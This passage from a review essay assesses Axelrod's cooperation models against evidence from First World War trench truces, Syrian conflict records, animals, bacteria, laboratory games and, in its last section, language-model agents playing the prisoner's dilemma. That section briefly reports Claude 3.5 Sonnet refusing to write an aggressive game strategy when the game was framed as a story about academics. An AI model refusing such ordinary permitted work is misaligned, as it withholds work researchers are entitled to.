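A close match can also hide a problem. If they had happened to pick the original tie rule first, their figures would have matched the published ones and nobody would have noticed the rule. Rand and Wilensky point out in *Verification and Validation through Replication* that replication tests whether a program reflects the model its authors had in mind, and may also change how well its output corresponds to the real world. Rebuilding a model from its description is therefore more informative than rerunning the original code, which is what Knight's team did with the tournament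 programs, though the original code is invaluable once the results disagree.

Axelrod's proposed standard test, halving and doubling every parameter, would have missed most of these choices. Riolo and colleagues varied how much a donor gives up and the number of meetings, but the choice between "no greater than" and "less than" is not a number that can be halved or doubled, and neither is the rule for ties or the order in which players update. A rate of cultural drift that starts at zero stays at zero when doubled. Modellers can test such choices only if they recognise them as choices, which is often hard for the person who made them.

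The models' simplicity made these choices much easier to find. Roberts and Sherratt needed to change only one limit, and Edmonds and Hales could run each version of the tag model with all three tie rules.

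## Do the simple models explain real cooperation?

Rebuilding a model shows whether its results follow from its assumptions, but not whether anyone cooperates for the reasons in the model. Evidence from real cases can confirm a general condition, for example that people cooperate more when they expect to meet again. It can also confirm that they use a particular strategy, such as Tit for Tat, though this is much harder to establish. Both kinds of evidence support Axelrod's explanation only if the people or animals were playing something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

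### Truces on the Western Front

Axelrod's most detailed real-world case is the trench warfare of the First World War, in which opposing units often held their fire. Tony Ashworth reconstructed this "live and let live" system from letters, archives and interviews with veterans in *Trench Warfare, 1914–1918* (1980). Some truces were complete, while others covered only mealtimes or places that both sides treated as safe. They arose even though senior commanders constantly tried to prevent them.

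Axelrod used Ashworth's history to try to explain how the truces started, what sustained them, why they broke down and why they were rare in other wars. He argued that each side gained in the short run by doing damage, because a weakened enemy would be less dangerous if headquarters ordered a major battle. But both preferred mutual restraint to mutual harm, and the same units faced each other long enough to reciprocate.

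Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, checked this account against Ashworth's and agree that many details fit. Units retaliated only to a limited extent when the other side broke a truce. They also showed what they could do by expertly shooting up an empty barn. When units rotated, experienced soldiers taught the newcomers the local rules, so a truce could outlast the men who had started it.

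Axelrod's most striking evidence is that the truces ended when headquarters began ordering frequent raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers could aim their shells to miss, but they couldn't fake a raid, because commanders expected either prisoners or casualties. Neither side could answer restraint with restraint, and retaliation escalated. This supports the idea that reciprocity requires players to control their own moves, but it isn't specific to Tit for Tat, since many other strategies would have failed too. Ashworth's history also shows that most of the front had no truce even before the raids increased.

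Other parts of the history fit less well.

| What Ashworth found | What Axelrod's basic model implies |
|---|---|
| Units typically retaliated about three times as strongly as the original breach | Tit for Tat retaliates once |
| Breaches were common, and soldiers developed ways to stop the retaliation that followed | Two Tit for Tat players never defect |
| Soldiers came to regard keeping a truce as a moral duty | The payoffs do not change |
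| Infantry had their own gunners shell the enemy's infantry, who then pressed their gunners to stop | Each side is a single player |
| Truces existed only about a quarter of the time | Both cooperation and defection can last |

The first two discrepancies are the least serious. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who defects once against Tit for Tat and then cooperates again gains 2 points and loses 3 in the next round. If the opponent retaliated for three rounds, the player would lose 9 points. Stronger retaliation therefore deters defection better, and it is still a form of reciprocity. Adding errors to the model would also produce breaches.

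The last row is a bigger problem. Units faced each other for long periods in many sectors, so a high chance of meeting again cannot by itself explain why only some of them made truces. Ashworth attributes much of the difference to the type of unit. Truces occurred overwhelmingly between ordinary units, because elite units had different attitudes and incentives. A researcher could represent this by giving elite units different payoffs, but would have learned about the difference from Ashworth, not from the model.

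### Were the soldiers in a prisoner's dilemma?

Other critics doubt that even the ordinary units faced the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. *Anarchy, egoism, and third images*, Gowa's (1986) review of Axelrod's book, quotes Ashworth's observation that restricting aggression increased a soldier's chances of survival. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *Methodology as ideology* that the soldiers held their fire simply because this immediately reduced their own risk. In a post for Good Authority, he adds that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get the soldiers to shoot. Arnold reports that Schüßler also questioned whether the trenches were a straightforward prisoner's dilemma.

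In a prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, at least in that round. A commenter on Gelman's blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* objected that Gelman had ignored repetition, and argued that in a single encounter a soldier would do better to shoot and go home with fame and money. The reply was that even in a single encounter, soldiers would have had no individual reason to risk their lives by shooting.

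The two accounts therefore disagree about what a unit would do if the enemy were holding its fire and could never retaliate. According to Axelrod, it would shoot, because weakening the enemy would make a later battle safer. According to Gelman, it would hold its fire unless someone made it shoot. Retaliation is consistent with both accounts, since soldiers who preferred peace might still retaliate to discourage an enemy whose officers wanted fighting.

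The answer may also depend on whom the game represents. In his 1984 review of Axelrod's book in The New York Review of Books, Ian Hacking accepted that the opposing units were in a prisoner's dilemma. A battalion might gain from weakening the enemy even if each soldier who fired took a personal risk. Gunners had different incentives, because they were harder to reach and the enemy could retaliate against the infantry instead. A single table of payoffs for "the soldiers" probably leaves out some differences that determined whether a truce lasted.

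A newer model, in Becchetti, Salustri and Solferino's *Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime* (2026), starts from something close to Gelman's view. It assumes that soldiers who have been in contact for a long time prefer mutual restraint to attacking a passive enemy, and that soldiers would rather fight back than be the only side to suffer losses. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to do what the other does. In the model, commanders can also penalise units for holding their fire.

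Suppose a unit gets 4 points when both sides show restraint, 3 when it attacks a passive enemy, 1 when both sides attack, and 0 when it is attacked and doesn't fight back. If a proportion p of enemy units show restraint, a unit averages 4p points by doing the same and 2p + 1 by attacking, so restraint is better when p is above one-half. If commanders penalize restraint by half a point, p has to be above three-quarters, and if they penalize it by 1 point, restraint is never better. A small increase in the penalty can therefore end restraint everywhere.

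Becchetti and colleagues' model includes the commanders, whom Axelrod's basic game leaves out. But in their basic model units meet random opponents, whereas real truces depended on facing the same enemy day after day. They also chose the assurance game partly because a prisoner's dilemma would leave little room for truces without outside enforcement. That is true of a single round but not of a repeated game. Their model offers another possible explanation of the truces, but its payoffs, like Axelrod's, are assumed.

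### What did the game add to the history?

Arnold argues that historians deserve the credit for explaining the truces, because Axelrod's game added nothing to Ashworth's account. Northcott and Alexandrova agree, and also deny that the game helped researchers know where to look, because the soldiers already understood reciprocity. One soldier wrote a short story in which British troops, ordered to take a prisoner or a body, visit the Germans with a stray dog and offer the dog and money in exchange for a volunteer. The Germans refuse, but hand over the body of a soldier who has just died, on the promise of a decent burial. The British deliver the body to headquarters, and officially the raid has taken place.

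The story supports Axelrod's claim that soldiers reasoned about reciprocity, but it weakens any claim that the game revealed this. Northcott and Alexandrova also argue that the game draws attention away from important questions, such as how the truces began and why most sectors had none. Their argument is less convincing as a general objection, since someone who knows the game can ask why cooperation failed where it seemed possible. The theory may have gained more from the history than it contributed to it. Axelrod acknowledged that the easiest way to fit the soldiers' sense of duty into the game would be to change their payoffs, which his tournaments did not allow.

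The game did make it easier to compare the trenches with other cases. Ashworth had explained cooperation in one war, and Axelrod suggested that the same condition, a long relationship between the same parties, also mattered in legislatures and business. Evidence from the trenches alone cannot confirm this broader hypothesis.

### A war as a sequence of moves

Northcott and Alexandrova complained in 2015 that researchers had put their effort into theory and seldom applied the prisoner's dilemma to detailed evidence from the field. Macmillan-Scott, Ünver and Musolesi have since tried to do this in *Game-theoretic agent-based modelling of micro-level conflict* (2024), which studies the fighting between ISIS and Kurdish forces in northern Syria from 2017 to 2019. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament* cites their study as an example of research that uses the Axelrod-Python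 library.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used records of attacks, based largely on news reports, in the 13 places with at least 50 recorded events. For each place and three-month period, they wrote the attacks as a sequence showing which side carried out each one. They then had strategies from Axelrod's tournaments and later research play one another, noted the patterns of defections, and searched for those patterns in the sequences. For example, when Tit for Tat plays an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting, the two take turns defecting. If the records showed ISIS and Kurdish forces attacking in turn, this pair of strategies would be one possible match.

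Most of the violence was one-sided. In Al Bukamal, at least 83 percent of interactions in every period matched a pattern of Kurdish attacks with no ISIS response. Another common pattern was four Kurdish attacks followed by one from ISIS. Only constant defection against a player that defects every fourth round produced this pattern, and neither strategy responds to its opponent. The researchers concluded that changes in territorial control mattered more than place or date, because outbreaks of violence followed the advancing Kurdish troops.

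The method could not have shown reciprocity sustaining peace. The records contain only attacks, and strategies that cooperate steadily with each other produce none, so the researchers discarded strategies that often led to lasting cooperation. They also say they do not interpret a lack of reported violence as cooperation. A force that chose not to retaliate and one that had just lost the town would look the same in the sequence of attacks.

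Several pairs of strategies can also produce the same pattern. An opponent that never responds to Kurdish attacks might always cooperate, or it might use Tit for Two Tats and be missing from the records for other reasons. The researchers acknowledge they can't identify individual strategies. News reports probably missed more attacks by ISIS than by Kurdish forces, which may make this problem worse. Across the region, ISIS's share of attacks rose as it lost territory, which might mean it was retaliating elsewhere, or that reporters could work more freely in the areas it had lost.

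The researchers also didn't measure whether the war had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. They treat it as equivalent to one version of the Hawk–Dove game, in which two players compete for something worth V. Two peaceful players get V/2 each, while an aggressive player takes all of V from a peaceful one. If the players took turns exploiting each other, each would still average V/2, the same as from steady cooperation. The second condition for a prisoner's dilemma rules that out.

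The study applies these strategies to detailed field data, which critics complained nobody did, but it doesn't provide the successful explanation that critics also demanded. Its main finding about territory came from comparing the attacks with the movement of the front, and a researcher could have made that comparison without the game.

Studies of relations between states have tested reciprocity more directly. The political scientist Paul Huth examined 58 attempts between 1885 and 1983 to deter an immediate threat. Defenders who matched the potential attacker's military preparations were 33 percent more likely to succeed than those who did less or more. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues review work by Joshua Goldstein and colleagues, who found that reciprocity between pairs of countries in the Middle East appeared necessary for long-term cooperation. These results support reciprocity as a policy,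 though the defenders who matched their opponents may have had other advantages.

### Sticklebacks and their reflections

In 1987, Manfred Milinski published an experiment with stickleback fish that seemed to give biologists a clear test of the theory. Sticklebacks often approach a predator to find out how dangerous it is, and going in pairs greatly reduces the risk to each. A fish that hangs back can learn from what happens to its companion while avoiding most of the danger. Milinski treated approaching together as cooperation and hanging back as defection.

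Manfred Milinski gave a single stickleback a companion by placing a mirror in its tank. In one position, the reflection kept level with the fish as it approached a predator, and in another, it fell behind. The fish usually came closer to the predator when its reflection kept up. A fish using a strategy like Tit for Tat should do this, but so should one that likes to stay near other fish. The experiment therefore showed that the companion's behaviour mattered but gave weaker evidence of why.

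The payoffs were harder to establish. If a fish at the back learns nearly as much as one at the front, hanging back may be the best choice in a single approach, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If it learns much less, approaching together may be better for both fish, and they would then need no reciprocity to cooperate. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to measure the value of the information and the danger at each distance from the predator in the same units, such as expected offspring. Arnold reports that Milinski and Geoffrey Parker more or less conceded in 1997 that biologists could not get the data to confirm or reject the model.

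Modellers went on citing the experiment. Hoffmann wrote in 2000 that the framework applied to "a host of realistic scenarios" and gave Milinski's article as the only example. By then, according to Arnold, Lee Dugatkin had reviewed research on animal cooperation and found no case where any of more than two dozen variants of the repeated game could be applied successfully. Peter Hammerstein wrote in 2003 that most repeated interactions between animals "do not even correspond to repeated games".

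Northcott and Alexandrova cite another survey, which found only one convincing example of a prisoner's dilemma in nature, among RNA viruses. The example shows that biologists can sometimes measure the payoffs. But a virus cannot remember how another virus treated it, so the example is evidence for the one-round game, not for Axelrod's theory of reciprocity.

### Bats, birds and worms

Vampire bats are a better candidate for reciprocity because they need help at different times. They live on blood, and a bat that fails to feed one night may receive regurgitated blood from another bat. The review *Reciprocity* describes field studies in which bats gave more help to those that gave more to them. In later experiments with captive bats, researchers removed one bat at a time from its group, withheld food for a day, then returned it and recorded which bats fed it.

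A correlation between help given and help received does not by itself show that bats repay favours. If every bat fed whichever hungry bat was closest, two bats that usually roosted together would often feed each other. Relatives might feed each other because they share genes. But bats also feed unrelated companions, so kinship cannot be the whole explanation.

Ripperger and Carter (2021), in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, report that food-sharing relationships develop through roosting together and grooming. They compared bats' behaviour during 21 months in captivity with their encounters in the wild, recorded by proximity sensors, and found that the captive relationships predicted which bats met while foraging. The bats seem to maintain long-term bonds through several kinds of behaviour, and do not have to copy a partner's last move.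 This fits the condition that cooperation depends on continuing relationships much better than it fits Tit for Tat.

Biologists still disagree about how common reciprocity is. The review *Game theory in biology* cites the conclusion that firm evidence is rare and that other explanations are more important. One is mutualism, in which animals cooperate because each benefits immediately. Pied flycatchers are a disputed case. Neighbours help one another mob predators, and some field experiments suggest that they reciprocate. But parents with a nest nearby often start the mob. Birds that join later face less danger and benefit if the predator leaves, so they might gain even if nobody returned the favour.

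By contrast, *Egg-trading worms start reciprocation with caution, respond with confidence* describes reciprocity as widely reported among animals, and notes that biologists no longer see limited mental ability as an obstacle to it. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Under the strict definition, an animal must help at an immediate loss to itself, and must do so because of what its partner did before. Under a looser definition that includes any regular exchange of benefits, reciprocity is common, but much of it might occur without the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

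### Retaliation among bacteria

Bacteria provide an unusually direct test of retaliation. Some species attack their neighbours with a needle that injects toxins. *Vibrio cholerae* fires in random directions, while *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* fires back from where another cell struck it. Smith, Brodmann and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of tit-for-tat in bacteria via the type VI secretion system*, asked why this retaliation would evolve.

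The agent-based model was much more detailed than Axelrod's, with 21 parameters. Rod-shaped cells grew, divided, pushed against one another and consumed a limited supply of food. Cells grew more slowly when they fired needles. In the main simulations, two hits from a different strain killed a cell.

Cells that fired back once for each hit usually did worse than random attackers. If every shot hits and two hits kill, the attacker strikes first, the retaliator strikes back, and the attacker's second shot kills the retaliator. But a retaliator that fires twice after the first hit kills the attacker before it can fire again. In the simulations, cells that retaliated twice beat random attackers at every firing rate and cell density the researchers tried. This advantage disappeared when a single hit was enough to kill. Retaliators that fired back in random directions usually lost.

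The model therefore implied that a successful retaliator should survive more than one hit, aim at its attacker and fire repeatedly. Earlier research had shown that *P. aeruginosa* does the first two, but nobody had tested the third. Smith and colleagues grew *P. aeruginosa* and *V. cholerae* together and filmed them under a microscope. At 500 firing sites, *P. aeruginosa* fired back between one and six times within five minutes, with a median of two. *V. cholerae* never fired repeatedly from the same site.

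This is better evidence for a model than the stickleback experiment, because the researchers made a specific prediction before they knew the result. But the model they tested was about competition. The bacteria retaliate to kill their rivals, not to persuade them to cooperate, and a retaliator gains nothing by ending its attacks. The version that failed was also exact one-for-one retaliation, the feature that gives Tit for Tat its name. The model's success depended a good deal on biological details that Axelrod would have left out, such as where a needle strikes a cell.

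### People playing for money

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of unknown payoffs because the experimenter pays subjects according to their points. The experimenter can also control w by announcing the chance that each round will be followed by another. The payments do not capture everything a subject may care about, such as fairness, but they are far easier to vary than the payoffs of a soldier or a fish.

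In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), the economist Pedro Dal Bó separated the effect of an uncertain future from the effect of playing more rounds. Some subjects played games with a three-quarters chance of continuing after each round, which last four rounds on average, while others played exactly four rounds. He also compared games with a one-half chance of continuing, which average two rounds, with games of exactly two. Subjects cooperated more when the end was uncertain, as the theory implies.

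In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette then tested when cooperation takes hold. Their subjects played many repeated games with changing partners, so they had time to learn. The temptation payoff was 50 points, mutual defection paid 25 and the sucker's payoff was 12. There were six versions of the game, which combined a reward for mutual cooperation of 32, 40 or 48 points with a one-half or three-quarters chance of another round.

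Axelrod's arithmetic for a population of reciprocators and defectors gives a prediction for each version. Suppose everyone either uses GRIM or always defects. The table shows what share of the other players must use GRIM before a player does better by using it too.

| Chance of another round | Reward of 32 | Reward of 40 | Reward of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-half | No share is enough | 72% | 38% |
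| Three-quarters | 81% | 27% | 16% |

With a reward of 40 and a one-half chance of continuing, for example, GRIM earns 80 points against itself and 37 against a defector, while constant defection earns 75 against GRIM and 50 against another defector. Compared with constant defection, GRIM earns 5 more points against a GRIM player and 13 fewer against a defector, so it does at least as well on average only if GRIM players make up at least 13/18 of the population.

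Experienced subjects mostly defected in the three versions where the required share is above one-half or no share is enough. Cooperation could have been an equilibrium in two of those versions, so meeting the folk theorem's condition was not enough to make people cooperate. Subjects cooperated most in the version that requires only 16 percent, but a required share below one-half did not guarantee high cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from many experiments for a 2018 survey and again found that high cooperation emerged only where it was robust to doubts about what the other player would do.

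These experiments provide the best evidence for the general conditions in Axelrod's theory. People cooperate more when the future matters more and when cooperation pays more, and they need enough other cooperators to make it worthwhile. The folk theorem had already implied that the future matters. The evolutionary calculation adds a reason why one equilibrium is easier to reach than another, and the experimental results broadly fit that calculation. But the calculation doesn't require a tournament or a computer, and it works equally well with GRIM or Tit for Tat.

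### Which strategies do people use?

Different strategies can produce the same steady cooperation, so observing it is not enough to identify which ones people use. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore asked subjects to specify a complete plan, which then determined their moves. Most chose one of three simple strategies: constant defection, Tit for Tat or GRIM. Their choices varied with the payoffs and the chance that the game would continue.

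This supports part of Axelrod's account, since many people actually choose Tit for Tat and most of the other strategies they choose are no more complicated. But people also choose GRIM, which finished last among the nice programs in his second tournament. GRIM can do well in the laboratory if partners seldom provoke it, whereas many of the programs submitted to Axelrod defected to test their opponents. A strategy's tournament ranking is therefore a poor guide to how many people will choose it.

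Errors change people's strategies too. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, reports an experiment in which players' chosen moves were sometimes reversed. Where the payoffs favoured cooperation, many subjects waited for more than one defection before retaliating, and many later tried to restore cooperation. This agrees with the simulations in which generosity helps when players make mistakes, but Tit for Tat retaliates too quickly to describe these subjects well.

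In laboratory experiments, as in Axelrod's basic model, the players are usually strangers who cannot talk, leave or build a reputation. Arnold points out that Axelrod's simulations are as artificial as these experiments, so agreement between the two does not show that either applies elsewhere. Northcott and Alexandrova add that cooperation varies greatly even among situations that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, because context strongly affects people's choices. A manager who knows these experiments could reasonably expect longer contracts to encourage cooperation between suppliers, but would still have to find out whether the suppliers gain by cheating and whether they can tell when a partner has cheated.

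## What changes when the agents are language models

Since 2023, many researchers have built agent-based simulations in which language models make the decisions. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue any text it is given, and it can follow instructions in ordinary language. A modeller can therefore describe a situation to the agents in words instead of writing a rule for each one. In several experiments on cooperation, the game is as simple as Axelrod's, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but the agents are far more complicated than any strategy in his tournaments.

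### How such a simulation works

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) sent a language model a new prompt (the text it receives) for every move. Each prompt contained the rules and payoffs, the chance that the game would end after each round, and the goal of maximising the total score. It also listed the moves so far, because the model kept no other record of the game. The model had to write out its reasons and then a single letter, C or D, which the software took as its move.

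Other researchers ask for a whole strategy in advance. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had language models describe strategies in words, had a language model translate each one into a program, and then ran the programs in an ordinary computer tournament. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times what it would do after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The answers give probabilities of cooperating like those in Press and Dyson's equations.

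Successful agents can leave more copies, as in Axelrod's simulations. New agents can also inherit strategies by reading those of successful agents and writing their own versions, and the changes they make act as mutations.

### Tournaments against the classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven small tournaments in 2025. Six included ten established strategies, such as Tit for Tat and GRIM, and two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Each of these twelve competitors began with two copies, making 24 players. After each of the first four phases, the software multiplied each competitor's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average and rounded the result. Three of the tournaments used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in how likely a game was to end.

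| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | Copies by the fifth phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 85% | GPT-4o mini 3, Gemini 2 |
| 25% | 87% | 77% | 2 of each |
| 75% | 96% | 2% | GPT-4o mini 0, Gemini 16 |

Gemini's moves fit Axelrod's theory. A 75 percent chance of ending makes w 0.25. At that value, even against Tit for Tat, a constant defector expects 5.33 points a game, while a constant cooperator expects only 4. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out. In one written reason, it mentioned the 75 percent chance but chose to cooperate because this "could foster trust". The other eight players at the end used Suspicious Tit for Tat, which always defects against a defector, so by then their moves were almost the same as Gemini's.

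Tit for Tat survived with two copies in the first two of these tournaments but did not spread. The most successful strategy at 10 percent was a program that estimated which of four simple strategies its opponent was using, and it grew from two copies to seven.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and some of the apparent stability came from rounding. A strategy with two copies that scored 10 percent above average would earn 2 × 1.1², or 2.42 copies, which rounds back to 2. At a 25 percent chance of ending, the population did not change. They call this an "equilibrium sweet spot", but rounding would have hidden small differences in score.

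The seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and dropped the classic strategies except a random player and the program that estimated its opponent's strategy. All three language models cooperated more than 92 percent of the time. Claude cooperated again after 63 percent of the rounds in which an opponent had exploited it, and Gemini after 9 percent. Claude's rate was well above the one-third that is safe in a long game, so an opponent that alternated between defecting and cooperating could have exploited it. None of the players did this systematically, and Claude finished with five copies, one fewer than Gemini.

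### Strategies written by language models

Willis and colleagues, writing in January 2025, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three styles of prompt. One style described the game directly, another had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt, and the third disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation.

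Twelve players then formed a population. Each player had one of the three attitudes and, before every game, drew a strategy at random from the 25 for that attitude. Each game lasted 1,000 rounds. After all the players had played each other, the software copied one of them, favouring those with higher scores, and the copy replaced a player chosen at random. This continued until everyone had the same attitude. If scores made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population.

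*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and increased the number of runs per condition from 100 to 500. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of runs that the aggressive attitude won across models and prompts.

| Aggressive players at the start | Chance of error in each move | Willis and colleagues | Zúñiga Bolívar |
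|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | None | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| One-third | 10% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| Two-thirds | None | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| Two-thirds | 10% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

In games without errors, aggression was a disadvantage for every model and prompt, though sometimes only a slight one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies averaged 1.42 points a round against its cooperative ones, which averaged 2.99 with one another. Most of the cooperative strategies resembled Tit for Tat, so they retaliated when the other player defected.

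The language models' strategies also shared Tit for Tat's weakness in recovering from mistakes. When moves could go wrong, Claude's cooperative strategies averaged only 2.07 points with one another, less than the 2.25 that two Tit for Tat players get in a very long game with errors. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62, so some of them must have recovered better. Newer models still had the problem. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the direct prompt, an aggressive majority took over in 12 percent of runs without errors and 60 percent of runs with them.

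The neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. In the same model's runs from an even start, each attitude won 49 percent of the time. Axelrod's ecological simulation ended similarly, with all the surviving nice programs scoring the same, so selection could no longer favor one over another.

The aggressive attitude can win without cooperation collapsing, because the label describes what the model was asked to write, not how the strategies behave. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its aggressive strategies, their average score with one another rose from 1.00 to 2.43 points a round. They now took over from a two-thirds majority in 59 percent of error-free runs, largely because they had become more cooperative.

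The two studies have matching designs, but a difference in how they translated strategies into code makes them harder to compare. Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o translate every strategy, whereas Zúñiga Bolívar had each company's model translate its own. The differences Zúñiga Bolívar found between companies could therefore come partly from the translation. All 500 runs of a condition also drew on the same 75 strategies. The runs precisely measure how much chance in selection affects the results, but not how much the results would change if a model wrote a new set of strategies.

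### Advice passed between generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, December 2024) reported an experiment with models that are now several generations old. The agents never met the same partner twice, so they could not use direct reciprocity. In each round, a donor chose how much of its resources to give away, and the recipient got twice that amount. The donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

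Each generation had 12 agents and played 12 rounds. The richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. After ten generations, average resources had grown substantially with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. In the example strategies, Claude's opening donation rose from 40 to 62 percent of its resources, while GPT-4o's fell from 20 to 6 percent.

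Even with Claude, only three of the five runs succeeded. The first generation donated 50, 53 and 54 percent on average in those three runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest there may be a threshold below which cooperation fails. Five runs are too few to establish one, and the model provides no way to calculate it. In Axelrod's population of defectors and Tit for Tat players, the threshold is one Tit for Tat player in seventeen, which can be calculated with a few lines of algebra.

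Vallinder and Hughes also couldn't say exactly why Claude did better. Their data were consistent with three explanations: its agents started out more generous, they punished stingy agents more effectively, or new agents tended to rewrite the survivors' advice in a more generous form. To isolate the last one, they would have had to compare new agents against a fixed population.

When donors could also spend some of their own resources to reduce a recipient's, Claude's agents became richer on average, although they used this option in fewer than one encounter in a thousand. The gain might have come from the threat of punishment or from the extra sentences in the prompt. Gemini's agents punished in 14 percent of encounters and became poorer.

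### Where the results agree with simpler models

Recent language models also defect consistently in a one-round dilemma, according to *CoopEval*, a 2026 comparison of ways to sustain cooperation. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and Leibo (February 2026) simulated three group dilemmas in which agents copied others who had earned more. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone ended up with little. This is consistent with the success of cooperation in the populations of 12, where the agents played in pairs and could retaliate against a particular opponent.

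Language models match theory and human behavior less closely when the expected length of the game changes. When Pal and colleagues raised the chance of the game ending after each round from 1 percent to 50 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less in some situations, as theory predicts and as people do in the laboratory. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B did not change their strategies.

Pal and colleagues also had the five models play games of exactly ten rounds against one another and against copies of themselves. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, while the other four models cooperated throughout. Backward induction therefore does not describe how these agents play. It did not describe the entrants to Axelrod's first tournament either, though some of those programs at least defected near the end.

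### How much depends on the wording

In their main experiment, Pal and colleagues called the two moves L and R and avoided the game's usual language. They then added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points."

| Model | Strategy with the neutral prompt | Strategy with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Defects only after being exploited in the previous round | Almost always defects |
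| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Close to Pavlov | Almost always defects |
| GPT-4o | GRIM | Almost always defects |
| GPT-5 | Between Claude's strategy and Pavlov | Pavlov with some randomness |
| Llama 3.3 70B | A generous form of Tit for Tat | GRIM |

The sentence did not change the game, because the original prompt already said that an agent's final reward was its total number of points. In a long game against a partner who retaliates, cooperating maximises that total. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave their models the same goal, and those models cooperated most of the time when games were likely to last. The two experiments used different models, and one asked for reasons while the other told the models to give none, so we cannot tell which difference mattered.

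Axelrod wanted simple assumptions in order to prevent this difficulty. He recommended halving and doubling every parameter, but written instructions have no numerical value to halve or double, and there are countless ways to word them. Changing the language model can matter as much as changing the wording. *CoopEval* cites reports that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds differences both between companies and between generations of models. Claude did best in the 2024 donation game and GPT-4o did worst, while GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model in the 2026 populations. Both the game and the models had changed, so we can't infer much about the companies from these rankings.

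Sensitivity to wording can also be an advantage. Willis and colleagues first disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a story about academics who could share their findings with a colleague or hide them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for this story, but not when they changed the academics to commercial engineers. The payoffs were the same in both versions, so a strategy such as Tit for Tat could not have distinguished between them. Real people might well respond differently to the two stories, and Northcott and Alexandrova criticised the simple game because context affects people's choices so much.

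An agent that responds to context helps explain human cooperation only if it responds as people do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five small, openly available models with people in repeated games, with fixed and changing partners. None of the five cooperated at the same rate as people. Larger models might come closer, but matching the human rate would not show that they respond as people do, because different strategies can produce the same rate.

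### Emergent or remembered?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may cooperate because that text describes reciprocity as successful. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises the same problem for the naming game, in which two agents each choose a word and get a reward if the words match. Simple agents that play it in pairs eventually settle on a shared word, and other researchers had reported that language models do too. Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game and reproduced its known result.

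The other group answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They agreed that training data could spoil some experiments but argued that emergence could still be studied. Their populations had also developed collective biases, and a committed minority of a certain size could sway the rest. They attributed both results to interactions among the agents.

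There is good evidence that models recognise the prisoner's dilemma. When Willis and colleagues disguised it, the models still wrote strategies that came from game theory. Pal and colleagues' neutral labels may not have hidden the game either, because their first experiment kept the familiar payoffs. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that language models did about as well as the best of 240 classical strategies, but memory could explain that result as well as reasoning could, since researchers have written about those strategies for decades.

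Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorization could not have helped their models much, because the games had uncertain lengths and included random players and other language models. They also point to the models' written reasons, which often discussed how long the game might last. This evidence rules out the models reciting a stored list of moves, but they may still have applied a remembered lesson. They could have learned from the existing literature that Tit for Tat is recommended for long relationships and defection for short ones. A written reason may also accompany a move without causing it. To test that, the researchers would have to change or remove the reasons and see whether the moves changed.

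Language models may have learned about reciprocity from their training data, but that data does not always determine whether a population of them cooperates. Vallinder and Hughes used the same model and prompts in all five of Claude's runs, yet cooperation grew in three and failed in two. Claude's training data was also the same in every run, so it could not have determined which runs would succeed. The outcome emerged from the agents' interactions.

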